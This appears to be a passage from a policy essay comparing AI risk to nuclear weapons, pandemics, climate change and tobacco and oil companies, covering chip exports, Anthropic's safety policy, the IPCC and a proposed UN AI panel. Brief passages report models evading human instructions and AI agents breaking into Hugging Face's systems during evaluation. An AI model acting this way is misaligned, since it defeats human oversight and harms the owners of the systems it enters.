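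Huang is right that a chip is not a bomb. A reader's comment on the Tom's Hardware article, which called one processor "0.001% of an atomic bomb factory", is a closer comparison. But the graphics card in a child's computer is a poor test of a policy on selling data centre chips in bulk, and Amodei's point about the casings does not depend on chips being weapons themselves.

Patel's uranium comparison fails in a way that neither man mentioned, because the United States does help other countries obtain enriched uranium. Klyman and Piliero describe arrangements with nearly 50 countries, which use the fuel in reactors and agree not to enrich any themselves. The comparison therefore implies selling chips under inspection, not refusing to sell them. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal, which Hatz also covers, partly follows this approach. It would offer broad access to AI's benefits while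 restricting chips and other essential inputs for countries that do not join. However, chips have no equivalent of reactor-grade uranium, which can fuel a power plant but is not enriched enough for a bomb.

Apart from the analogies, the two men disagreed about facts. Patel held that any extra computing power would help China train better models and run more copies of them, including models that can find unknown flaws in American software. He estimated that Huawei's chip has a half to a third of the H200's performance. Huang answered that Chinese firms use twice as many, that the export ban had strengthened China's own chip industry, and that half the world's AI developers are in China and America should not give them up. When Patel asked why Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's chips, Huang said Nvidia's were better. He thereby conceded much of Patel's argument about the harm from selling,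 though the benefits could still be larger.

Both sides have money at stake. Miessler thinks Huang's income keeps him from hearing the objection. Huang complained that the export ban serves one AI company at the expense of the rest of the industry. TechRadar notes that Nvidia has itself invested more than $10 billion in Anthropic. Huang does not always object to nuclear comparisons. TechSpot reports that he likened the AI race to the Cold War and the Manhattan Project in an interview with Joe Rogan, and a July 2026 headline by Ho reads *Jensen Huang says sovereign AI development tops nuclear weapons*, where "sovereign AI" means a country's own AI programme.

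The argument had reached the White House by the autumn. Stan (2026), in *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei's AI warnings at the White House*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Huang challenged Amodei there and led a push to rename AI "super intelligence". In June, Amodei had made a looser nuclear comparison in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), likening AI's effect on policy to the way nuclear weapons reshaped geopolitics. That version is much harder to call stupid, but it doesn't help decide whom to sell chips to.

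### A ceiling on capability

In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed something closer to an arms control treaty. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported on 23 November that Jakub Pachocki wanted shared limits on AI development, with perplexity as the common measure. On 30 November Altman and Brockman made their own call for limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, and also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

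New START also set a ceiling, limiting America and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, and it let each side send inspectors to check. A ceiling on AI would need a unit of measurement, and one candidate is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 20 is, on average, as unsure of the next word as someone choosing among 20 equally likely words, so lower numbers mean better prediction. Anyone with access to the model and an agreed text can calculate it.

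Perplexity is a worse unit than a warhead, though. A model can become much better at programming or hacking in the later stages of training without predicting ordinary text any better. Nobody knows at what perplexity people would lose control of AI, whereas the effects of one warhead are roughly known. Checking the figure would also require access to models that companies have not released. Amodei's proposal to place outside evaluators inside AI companies would help with that. He takes the idea from banking, where supervisors sometimes work among the staff.

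A ceiling would also need the right signatories. Altman and Brockman were addressing other laboratories, and Amodei warns that some kinds of coordination between companies raise legal problems that only governments can remove. An agreement among American companies would not bind Chinese ones.

The nuclear practice that has come closest to adoption for AI is a more modest one, the hotline. In his November essay, Amodei welcomes steps by the White House to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on theirs in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. It required no inspectors or unit of measurement, and the two sides did not have to agree on who was ahead.

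## Pandemics and engineered pathogens

Speakers connect AI with disease in three ways, which call for different policies.

| Claim | Who is at fault | Implied policy |
|---|---|---|
| AI progress grows like an epidemic | Officials who wait for proof | Acting while the danger still looks small |
| AI companies resemble laboratories that make viruses more dangerous | Researchers who gamble with other people's lives | Containment rules and moratoria |
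| AI can help someone make a pathogen | Terrorists, hostile states, careless suppliers | Safeguards in AI models and checks on DNA orders |

The claim about making pathogens is a prediction that AI will help cause outbreaks, not a comparison, so it could be true even if AI had nothing in common with a virus.

### Acting before the danger is visible

Suppose an outbreak begins with 100 infected people and doubles every three days. After 30 days, about 102,000 people are infected. Officials who act a week earlier face an outbreak about a fifth of that size. Official counts also lag behind the epidemic, because people get tested some time after they catch the disease. If the delay is ten days, the count shows about a tenth of the true number.

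Anthropic has a similar problem in measuring its own research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of the company's stock market prospectus. In October 2026 Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it announced that it had met a threshold in its safety policy for AI helping to double the pace at which AI capabilities improve. It based this on its expectations of future models, not on observations of current ones. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had calculated from Anthropic's unpublished figures that progress was already 1.97 times as fast as before, though most of the researchers involved doubted that the company had crossed the threshold by mid-July.

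The comparison fits less well for the causes of growth. An epidemic grows because infected people infect others, and it slows when it runs out of people to infect. AI progress depends largely on companies buying chips and hiring researchers, and they could choose to do less of both. The closest parallel to contagion is AI that speeds up AI research. Doctors also usually know early in an epidemic that the disease kills, whereas people who agree that AI is improving exponentially may still disagree about whether the result will be harmful.

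### AI companies as virology laboratories

*Gain-of-function* research gives an organism a new or stronger ability. The controversial kind makes a virus deadlier or more contagious to learn how viruses might evolve in nature. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka reported that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters said the work showed which mutations to watch for. Critics said an accident could start a pandemic.

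Some AI companies defend themselves in much the same way, arguing that careful people should build dangerous systems first and study them. In both cases a few specialists create a hazard, and everyone else bears part of the risk. The main difference is that AI companies earn their income from the models they build, whereas virologists don't sell their viruses.

In 2004 the SARS virus escaped from a laboratory in Beijing, infecting nine people and killing one. Officials ended the outbreak by tracing and quarantining contacts. They could not contain a stolen AI model this way, because thieves could copy it to any number of computers.

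In *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn't Throw Bioweapons* (2026), the virologist Angela Rasmussen uses the comparison to criticize AI companies, writing that institutions and governments regulate virology at several levels and that virologists are not allowed to take catastrophic risks. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that pressure on AI companies has grown after incidents in which models appeared to evade human instructions. Rasmussen has a point about outside supervision, but the SARS leak happened in a field that already had safety rules. The comparison therefore supports holding AI companies to at least the standards of virology, but it doesn't show that those standards are enough.

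### AI as a tool for making pathogens

The evidence that AI could help someone make a biological weapon has grown, but it remains disputed. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the available studies and concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk. Several generations of models have been released since then. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong, expert virologists scored 22 percent on questions in their own specialities, while the best AI models scored about 45 percent.

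By February 2026, Anthropic could no longer make a strong argument that a given model's biological risk was low. Anthropic (2026) explained that its models passed most of the quick tests it could run, but passing did not prove the risk was high. It had also supported an extensive trial in a working laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

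That autumn, Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking its Claude model for help enhancing pathogens or toxins, according to *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026). MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* ("The day AI creates bioweapons", 2026) describes a drug-discovery program that, run in reverse, generated 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours, and adds that many scientists consider existing safeguards sufficient.

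Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* counts one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001. It argues that AI-enabled weapons seem more imminent in public debate than they do to practitioners, partly because advocacy groups have reasons to stress the worst cases. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* says experts disagree because no AI-enabled biological attack has happened yet. Bioterrorism may become more common if AI removes whatever has made it rare, so the scarcity of past attacks is only weakly reassuring.

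Listeners can easily mistake evidence for one of the three claims for evidence of another. Kaelber writes that Anthropic's five cases intensified the debate over slowing AI. The cases show that people try to misuse AI, but not that AI progress resembles an epidemic or that a model might escape its makers. The sentence "AI could cause the next pandemic" is also ambiguous. Someone who takes it literally may think the problem is solved once DNA suppliers check their orders, while someone who takes it figuratively may overlook a real danger of biological attack. Speakers can avoid this confusion by saying whether they mean an actual pathogen.

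### What the remedies do in biology

The best-known moratorium on gain-of-function research followed accidents at American government laboratories in 2014, including the possible exposure of staff to live anthrax. That October the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. Officials exempted about half of the affected projects. They lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with a review of individual proposals. The pause worked because the government was paying for the research, but it did not bind private or foreign laboratories. Private investors pay for most AI development, so a government would need a law to pause it.

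Anthropic's training delay of November 2026 was voluntary, and ABC News reports that the company will extend it if safety has not progressed enough by January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) instead describes a pause in the general release of new models. Delaying training is like not doing a virus experiment, whereas withholding a release is like keeping the virus in a freezer, where it could still leak. Amodei also wants governments to block the training or release of models that reach certain capabilities without matching safety measures. This would resemble the 2017 review process more than the 2014 pause.

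Screening is meant to prevent deliberate misuse. Companies that make DNA to order compare each order with sequences from known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. AI companies can screen requests in a similar way. Anthropic (2026) describes plans for access controls, programs that check questions and answers as users type, slower monitoring for suspicious patterns, and a rapid response when someone gets around the safeguards. Screening is weakest against threats that don't resemble known ones. In 2025 Microsoft researchers showed that toxins redesigned with AI could get past the software that DNA suppliers used, and the suppliers then updated it.

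*Outbreak reporting* depends on governments admitting bad news. Under the International Health Regulations, a country must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of judging that an event may be an international emergency. Countries can be penalized for reporting. After South Africa reported the Omicron variant of Covid in November 2021, other countries banned travellers from the region within days. An AI company that publishes its incidents likewise gives its critics material that more secretive rivals withhold, which is a reason to require reports from all AI companies.

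A lockdown slows a disease by reducing contact between people. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, the epidemic shrinks only when infectious contacts fall by more than two thirds. Slowing the spread gives hospitals time to cope and scientists time to develop a vaccine. A halt to the most advanced AI training could likewise give safety researchers time, but its direct costs would fall mainly on a few companies and their investors, and nobody would have to stay at home. Calling a halt a lockdown makes it sound much more burdensome for the public than it would be.

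### From biosafety levels to AI Safety Levels

American laboratories use four *biosafety levels*, which match precautions to the organism and the work. In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy built on *AI Safety Levels* (ASLs), which it described as "modeled loosely" on the biosafety levels.

| Level | Biosafety | AI safety, 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless microbes on an open bench | A chess program or a 2018 language model; no special measures |
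| 2 | Salmonella; restricted access, and enclosed cabinets for work that releases droplets | Models whose help with weapons is unreliable or available elsewhere; basic security and misuse rules |
| 3 | Tuberculosis; air flows inwards, and staff work in cabinets | Models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or act on their own to a limited degree; strong security and expert testing |
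| 4 | Ebola; full-body suits with their own air supply, or sealed cabinets | Not yet defined |

Anthropic (2023) committed to pausing the development of more powerful models whenever its safety measures fell behind. It acknowledged that, unlike the highest biosafety levels, which cover existing pathogens, its higher AI levels covered systems that nobody had built. A closer precedent may be the American rules on recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from different organisms. In 1974 leading biologists asked colleagues to suspend some of these experiments. The experiments resumed after a conference at Asilomar the next year, under precautions graded by estimated hazard, even though many of the organisms did not yet exist. Officials relaxed the rules as evidence of safety accumulated.

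Another mismatch is that companies release AI on purpose because it is useful, whereas labs do not supply pathogens such as Ebola to customers. Anthropic's 2023 policy therefore had one set of measures for containing models and another for deploying them. In announcing the policy, Anthropic also compared it to the testing of cars and aircraft before they go on sale.

In May 2025 Anthropic activated its level 3 safeguards, aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons. The levels also cover other risks, but people could easily assume they concern only biology, because they are modelled on biosafety levels and level 3 was activated over biological weapons.

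Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, partly because it had often been unable to tell whether a model had crossed a level. The latest version in its change log, the July *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), still uses the levels to describe current safeguards but not to plan for future models, because fixed lists of controls proved too rigid. It instead sets capability thresholds and sets out what a developer should be able to argue at each one. One threshold is a model that can substitute for scarce specialists, so that a well-funded team could develop a new weapon with consequences comparable to Covid-19's or worse. Another is the research acceleration that Anthropic announced in November.

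Anthropic has also dropped its general promise to pause. It now commits to delaying a highly capable model until it can make a strong safety case only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead or when its competitors have all shown strong safety measures. It argues that if it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace, though it says it may still pause in other cases. In biosafety, a laboratory that cannot handle Ebola safely is not allowed to handle it just because a rival might. Anthropic adopted biosafety's graded levels but could not adopt its outside inspectors, who can stop work. It now recommends that third parties judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate.

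In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research group that studies AI governance, counts 11 other companies with frameworks similar to Anthropic's. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to admit its constraints than to retain promises it will not fulfill, but says the overall effect depends on how Anthropic applies the changes and how its competitors react.

### The case against the comparison

David Manheim argues in *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* that the differences between the two fields outweigh the similarities. Pathogens attack bodies, which change little, have evolved defences and are heavily researched. AI could do harm through computers, courts, politics, infrastructure and the economy, few of which were designed to withstand such an attack. Public health also has money, institutions and a treaty banning biological weapons. Manheim puts annual global health spending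 at tens of trillions of dollars. The actual total is closer to 10 trillion, but that is still far more than the estimate of at most tens of millions for managing AI risk.

The argument about standards is now the most out of date. Manheim wrote that no body existed to receive reports about AI incidents and that no rules required safety standards. By 2026, Anthropic could cite laws in California and New York, and a European code of practice, that were starting to require the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks. California also requires developers to report serious incidents to the state. These rules are still much newer and less extensive than those for infectious disease.

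Some replies challenged the biology. One commenter noted that pathogens also attack crops and ecosystems, and another doubted that any immunologist would call the immune system well understood. Manheim answered that immunologists at least have accepted ways to find out, such as laboratory tests followed by trials, while nobody can verify that an AI system is safe without deploying it. This answer is the strongest part of the case, because biosafety levels depend on knowing roughly what an organism does.

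The most useful objection came from a commenter named Steve, who, like one of Barnett's critics, wanted to judge a comparison by the point it makes. Manheim replied that people were in fact making careless comparisons, and that these do mislead. They ended up agreeing on a good deal. Manheim accepted statements that specify the similarity, such as saying that AI progress is exponential and that Covid showed the need to intervene early. Manheim still rejected "AI needs to be regulated the way biological pathogens are", because it doesn't indicate which rules should carry over. In Steve's example, he said that society welcomes millions of amateurs working on programming languages but not on new viruses, and then promised to explain why AI belongs with the viruses, an explanation that headlines usually leave out.

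### What Covid did to the comparison

In 2023 Hendrycks could cite Covid as proof that neglected dangers can become disasters, but many people remember the pandemic mainly for closed schools and disputed rules. Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists fell from 87 percent in April 2020 to 73 percent in October 2023, and from 85 to 61 percent among Republicans. The overall figure rose to 76 percent a year later. Pew did not ask about AI, so these figures suggest which groups may resist a pandemic comparison but not how strongly.

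The epidemic comparison probably has the most serious drawback, because it implies that people should accept restrictions on experts' word before they can see the harm. Many Americans feel they did that in 2020 and regret it. The laboratory comparison brings up the dispute over Covid's origin. American intelligence agencies still disagree about whether the virus came from an infected animal or a laboratory accident, and several hold their view with low confidence. People who suspect a laboratory may find the comparison with AI companies persuasive, but those who regard that theory as a slur on scientists may stop listening.

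Speakers also risk offending the experts whose authority they want to borrow, as Rasmussen's reply shows. Speakers who want a biological precedent for caution can instead cite the recombinant DNA moratorium of 1974. Scientists imposed it on themselves before any disaster, and it did not affect the public's daily life.

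## Climate change

In May 2023, shortly after leaving Google, Geoffrey Hinton told Reuters that he did not want to "devalue" climate change but thought AI "might end up being more urgent" (The Star, *AI pioneer says its threat to world may be 'more urgent'*, 2023). He added that climate change has an obvious remedy: "you just stop burning carbon". With AI, Fortune (2023) quotes him as warning, "it's not at all clear what you should do".

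Hinton was ranking the two dangers. Others go further and argue that AI is the same kind of problem as climate change, and that governments should therefore handle it the same way.

### Where the problems are alike

Many polluters contribute to climate change, and everybody shares the harm. A country that emits 1 percent of the world's carbon dioxide pays the whole cost of its cuts but gets only a small part of the benefit. Similarly, an AI company that delays a model loses customers, while everyone, including its rivals, shares any gain in safety. The comparison best fits the danger from careless competition. It fits misuse less well, because police can look for a particular culprit, such as a terrorist or a hacker.

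With both fossil fuels and AI, the profits come before the harm. Oil companies sell fuel today, and the carbon dioxide warms the planet for centuries. AI companies earn money now from systems whose successors may be dangerous. But most of the people who profited from coal in 1950 died before the worst of the warming, while today's AI executives may well live to see the effects of their products. That should make them more careful, but a company that stops alone still faces the risk from the others.

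Scientists also gave early warnings about both climate change and AI. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 how far extra carbon dioxide would warm the Earth. Bengio and colleagues trace worries about losing control of AI to three founders of computing, Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, who wrote about them in the 1950s and 1960s. No country can solve either problem alone. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of AI dangers, finds that immediate economic interests conflict with collective safety in both cases.

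### A panel of experts

Several proposals for governing AI draw on the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies set up in 1988. Hundreds of scientists volunteer to assess published studies for the IPCC, which does no research of its own, and thousands more comment on the drafts. The reports use defined terms for certainty. "Very likely", for example, means a probability of at least 90 percent. The IPCC (2024) says its reports are relevant to policy but do not tell governments what to do.

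The IPCC's 195 member governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line. This bargaining has removed whole sections, according to Aberystwyth University's *Inside the political struggle at the IPCC* (2024). But governments find it hard to dispute a sentence later if they have approved it. In Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the IPCC's current deadlock, Bill Hare of the research group Climate Analytics recalls that IPCC scientists pushed back on countries' arguments during the 2023 review of the Paris Agreement.

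*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposed a similar body, a Commission on Frontier AI. Two such efforts have since begun. World leaders commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* at the Bletchley Park summit in Britain in November 2023, and Bengio chairs it. He also co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

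| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | 1988 | 2023 summit; first report in January 2025 | August 2025 |
| Role of governments | Approve the summary line by line | Nominate experts who comment on drafts | Appoint the 40 members |
| Full reports | Every six or seven years | Yearly so far | Yearly, with shorter briefs in between |
| Recommends policies | No | No | No |

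Governments disagreed about how independent the UN's AI panel should be. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the talks in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The developing countries wanted governments to have some say in running the panel, which richer countries fiercely opposed. Nearly everyone wanted to keep technology companies from influencing the panel, yet four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms.

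The IPCC's recent history supports the richer countries' position. Its current round of reports began in July 2023, and governments still have not agreed when to publish the three main volumes. Some want them ready in time for a review of climate pledges in 2028. Others, including India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia, say poorer countries need more time to prepare and check them. Kari De Pryck, a researcher at the University of Geneva, sees obstruction but also legitimate concerns about fairness. On 4 December 2026, after six meetings without a deal, governments approved a budget for 2027 and put off the decision on the timetable again, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

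According to participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), the IPCC's need for consensus has exposed it to governments that prefer low estimates of risk, and its reports have tended to understate how fast the climate is changing. They said an AI panel would face similar pressure, because AI developers have strong commercial reasons to play down the dangers of their systems.

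Even a yearly report may be too slow for AI. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues, using research published before December 2025, judged that AI systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. That September the UN panel published a brief about AI agents that had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was evaluating them. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio says that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it came together that summer in a real system rather than in a laboratory, and that this was not an isolated case of misaligned goals. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not find the uncertainty reassuring. Oweke points out that such briefs, which are faster to produce,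 get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

A panel can also be too cautious about naming causes. Salvaggio (2026) complains in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that the panel's definition of AI avoids mentioning the people who develop and train it. The IPCC, by contrast, attributes global warming to human activity, mainly the burning of fossil fuels.

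*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites Hadrien Pouget and Claire Dennis's advice to produce several complementary reports, because countries differ in their priorities and expertise. The two existing bodies roughly follow this advice, but the same scientist heads both, which makes them less independent of each other and gives critics a single person to attack.

### Caps, taxes and treaties

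Under an emissions cap, a government limits the total tonnes of carbon dioxide that companies may emit and issues permits, which the companies can trade. The European Union has run such a scheme since 2005. Trading works because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, so it doesn't matter who ends up with the permits.

The closest AI equivalent to emissions trading would be a cap on the total computing power used for training, with permits that companies could trade. But the danger from AI probably depends more on the most capable single system than on the total. Suppose ten companies each receive permits for 100 units. One of them could buy 500 more and train a model with six times the computing power its original share allowed, without breaking the cap. A limit on each model would prevent this, but it would resemble arms control more than emissions trading.

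A carbon tax makes polluters pay for the damage they do. If a tonne of carbon dioxide does $100 of damage, a tax of $100 gives companies a reason to avoid every tonne they can avoid for less. Nobody can estimate the damage from AI per unit of computing power in the same way, and a company that expects to dominate the world economy might pay almost any tax. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that a limit is safer than a tax when the cost of compliance is uncertain and damage rises steeply beyond some level. If AI becomes dangerous above a certain capability, his argument favours a limit. A tax could still raise money for safety research or workers who lose their jobs.

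Nearly every country belongs to the UN climate convention, which takes decisions by consensus, so a few governments can hold up the rest. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country writes its own pledge and faces no penalty for missing it. Using the same membership and consensus rule for AI would give a veto to many countries that have no advanced AI companies. *The AI Risk Spectrum* suggests that AI is harder to govern than the climate because it moves faster, has more immediate effects on competition and involves more diverse actors. The last point is doubtful for the most advanced systems, because a handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China, train the leading models, while every country burns fossil fuels. An agreement between those two governments could cover most of the danger without waiting for other countries.

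The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is a more encouraging precedent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* attributes its success to clear scientific agreement, the availability of substitutes and financial help for poorer countries. Governments could copy the financial help by sharing the benefits of AI, but scientific agreement and substitutes are harder to find for AI.

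### Agreed physics, disputed forecasts

Scientists have measured carbon dioxide in the air continuously since 1958. In 2021 the IPCC estimated that every 1,000 billion tonnes emitted by people warms the planet by about 0.45 degrees Celsius. The world emits roughly 40 billion tonnes a year, which adds nearly half a degree every 25 years. A government can therefore choose a temperature limit and work out how much more carbon dioxide the world can emit before reaching it. Governments can't do the same calculation for AI, because nobody knows how much risk each new model adds.

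Climate scientists still disagree about some numbers. The IPCC's likely range for the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide is 2.5 to 4°C, but even the bottom of that range is serious. Estimates of the risk from AI vary much more widely. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts find extinction through loss of control plausible and others find it implausible, because they disagree about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will behave and where people will deploy them. A quarter of the researchers in the 2022 AI Impacts survey put the chance of the worst outcome at zero. Many leading AI scientists are seriously worried, but scientists do not agree about AI as they do about the climate, and an informed opponent can easily refute a speaker who says they do.

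AI could also become dangerous much more suddenly than climate change. Parts of the climate system can pass a point of no return, but a collapsing ice sheet would still take centuries to raise the sea to its full extent. An AI company might go from a manageable system to an unmanageable one within a single training run, or within months if AI speeds up its own development. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, published in July 2026, warns that clear evidence may arrive only after the chance to act has passed. Governments that act late on climate change can still limit further warming, but acting after losing control of a superintelligence might be too late to limit the harm.

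Hinton's point about the remedy needs a qualification, because knowing the remedy for climate change has not made it easy to apply. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are more than 60 percent higher than in 1990. People who want to halt the development of superintelligence also think their remedy is perfectly clear, and they too have difficulty getting everyone to adopt it. The more important difference is that wind turbines produce the same electricity as a coal plant, while the most advanced AI has no equally good replacement, so a halt would mean giving up or delaying its benefits. Specialised systems, such as programs that only predict the shapes of proteins, could replace it for some purposes.

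### What the comparison costs a speaker

Climate change already has the prominence in people's minds that campaigners want for AI. In the summer of 2024, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to list three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, without giving them options to choose from.

| Cause of extinction | Share naming it |
|---|---|
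| Climate change | 58 percent |
| Nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction | 42 percent |
| Pandemics | 37 percent |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25 percent |
| Natural disasters | 10 percent |
| AI | 9 percent |

In a 2023 YouGov poll that did offer a list, 17 percent of Britons picked AI and only 38 percent picked climate change. Rethink Priorities suggests that AI may not come to mind until somebody mentions it, or that people fear looking silly for bringing it up. The gap may have narrowed since 2024, as AI has been in the news much more. But a speaker who says that AI is more dangerous than climate change is probably still asking many listeners to rank AI above their greatest fear. Some people rejected the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement because they thought climate change was more pressing. Hinton's approach of first saying that climate change is also a huge risk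 avoids some of this resistance.

Comparing AI to climate change also brings in party politics. In the British survey, Labour and Liberal Democrat voters tended to name climate change more often than Conservative and Reform voters. Reform voters tended to be the most likely to name AI. Rethink Priorities advises caution about this result, because people who left out climate change had more room on their list for something else. Still, a climate comparison may put off the voters who were most likely to name AI.

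In the United States, climate policy changes with the party in power. President Trump withdrew the country from the Paris Agreement, and TerraDaily cited reports that the US government would not send a delegation to an IPCC meeting in China. AI safety does not yet divide American voters in this way. In the Change Research poll that Swartz reported, more Republicans supported regulating AI than opposed it. Comparing AI regulation to climate policy in front of a mixed American audience risks creating a similar division. The comparison is safer with an audience that already supports climate action.

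Comparing AI to climate change also suggests the wrong timetable. Governments set climate targets for 2030, 2050 and beyond, so listeners may assume that they have decades to deal with AI, though it would take an experiment to show that they do. A speaker can guard against this by giving a date.

AI also affects the climate directly, because data centres use a great deal of electricity. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) tested how people respond to messages about AI's effects on energy use and emissions. The study divided 2,142 Americans into five groups. Two groups read that AI could cut energy use and emissions from buildings. Two others read that AI's demand for electricity could rival that of whole countries, and that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. Within each pair, one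 text cited a scientist and the other a news article. The fifth group read nothing.

People who read nothing rated AI's effect on the environment as slightly positive, at 8.5 on a scale from -100 to 100. The favourable texts raised the rating by about 21 points and the unfavourable ones lowered it by 29. The unfavourable texts also raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by about 5 points, from an average of 42, and lowered expectations of AI's effect on humanity by about 10. It made almost no difference whether the information came from a scientist or a journalist.

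Brodeur and colleagues tested messages about electricity, not the comparison between AI risk and climate risk. The mildly positive rating from the group that read nothing also counts against the idea that people automatically connect AI with polluting data centres. But the experiment shows that very little text is enough to make them do so. The remedy for that pollution is environmental regulation, which would do nothing about misalignment, since a misaligned system running on solar power would be just as dangerous. A speaker who uses the comparison should therefore say early that it is not about electricity.

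### How a warning became institutions

The climate comparison is most useful because it shows governments building institutions before they had proof. In their first report, in 1990, IPCC scientists wrote that the warming so far could still be natural variation, and that they were unlikely to detect the human effect unequivocally for a decade or more. Governments still signed the UN climate convention in 1992. They have met under it almost every year since 1995, and the IPCC's fifth round of reports informed the temperature goal of the Paris Agreement. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, organise a similar process for AI. It notes that each of the IPCC's six main reports has been closely tied to international climate policy.

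Governments founded the IPCC in 1988, before scientists agreed that human activity was warming the climate. This precedent is a reply to people who say that nobody should regulate AI until scientists agree that it is dangerous. It is not evidence that such institutions work, since emissions kept rising and the Paris Agreement came 27 years later. Oil companies spent part of that time disputing the science in public.

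AI governance has so far moved through the early stages faster than climate governance did. The Bletchley summit took place in November 2023, the UN created its AI panel less than two years later, and governments held the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. But AI still has no equivalent of the 1992 convention. A speaker who wants one could say that governments signed a climate treaty before scientists could prove that people were warming the planet, and that they should do the same for AI by a particular year. The speaker would then be requesting a specific action without claiming that scientists agree about AI or implying that the work can take another 27 years.

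## Tobacco, oil and social media companies

Oil companies disputed climate science that their own researchers had helped to establish, and critics of the AI industry expect it to behave the same way. These critics are comparing the conduct of companies rather than the hazards of their products. They accuse companies of hiding harms they know their products cause, paying for favorable research and lobbying against regulation.

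Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in November 2025 that AI companies that kept quiet about the dangers could end up like the cigarette and opioid companies, which knew of dangers but neither talked about them nor prevented them. Silence and inaction are separate faults, since a company could disclose a danger and still do nothing to prevent it.

### What the cigarette companies did

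In December 1952 Reader's Digest reported on studies linking smoking to lung cancer, and cigarette sales soon fell. Tobacco companies hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, and in January 1954 they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers, promising to treat people's health as their first responsibility and to pay for independent research. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) traces what happened to that promise.

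By 1986, the tobacco industry's research council had boasted, accurately, of spending over $130 million and producing nearly 2,600 scientific papers. But lawyers usually chose the projects, and they turned down proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous or nicotine was addictive. Most of the money went to work unrelated to smoking and health, and some went to studies that might link lung cancer to something else, such as keeping pet birds. Jurors in a 1990 trial in Mississippi saw a list of the universities and medical schools the council had supported.

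Tobacco company staff wrote things in private that differed from the companies' public statements. In 1963 the top lawyer at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote in a memo that nicotine is addictive. A 1969 memo from the same company included the line "Doubt is our product." In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

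Lawsuits eventually exposed the contradiction. In *discovery*, the stage before a trial when each side must hand over relevant documents, the state of Minnesota obtained roughly 35 million pages from the industry. Minnesota settled for over $6 billion in May 1998. That November, the four largest companies agreed to pay 46 other states at least $206 billion over 25 years. They also stopped advertising with billboards and cartoon characters, closed the research council and put their documents online. The companies raised the price of a pack by 45 cents almost at once, so smokers paid much of the cost of the settlement.

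### Why oil is the closer match

In 1977, Exxon scientist James Black told the company's managers that burning fossil fuels was the most likely way for people to change the climate. Geoffrey Supran and colleagues found in 2023 that most of Exxon's warming projections from 1977 to 2003 had proved accurate. Yet Exxon belonged to a lobbying group that fought emissions limits, and in 2000, after merging with Mobil, it was still buying newspaper space to call the science unsettled. After journalists published the internal documents in 2015, New York took ExxonMobil to trial in 2019 over what it had told investors, but lost.

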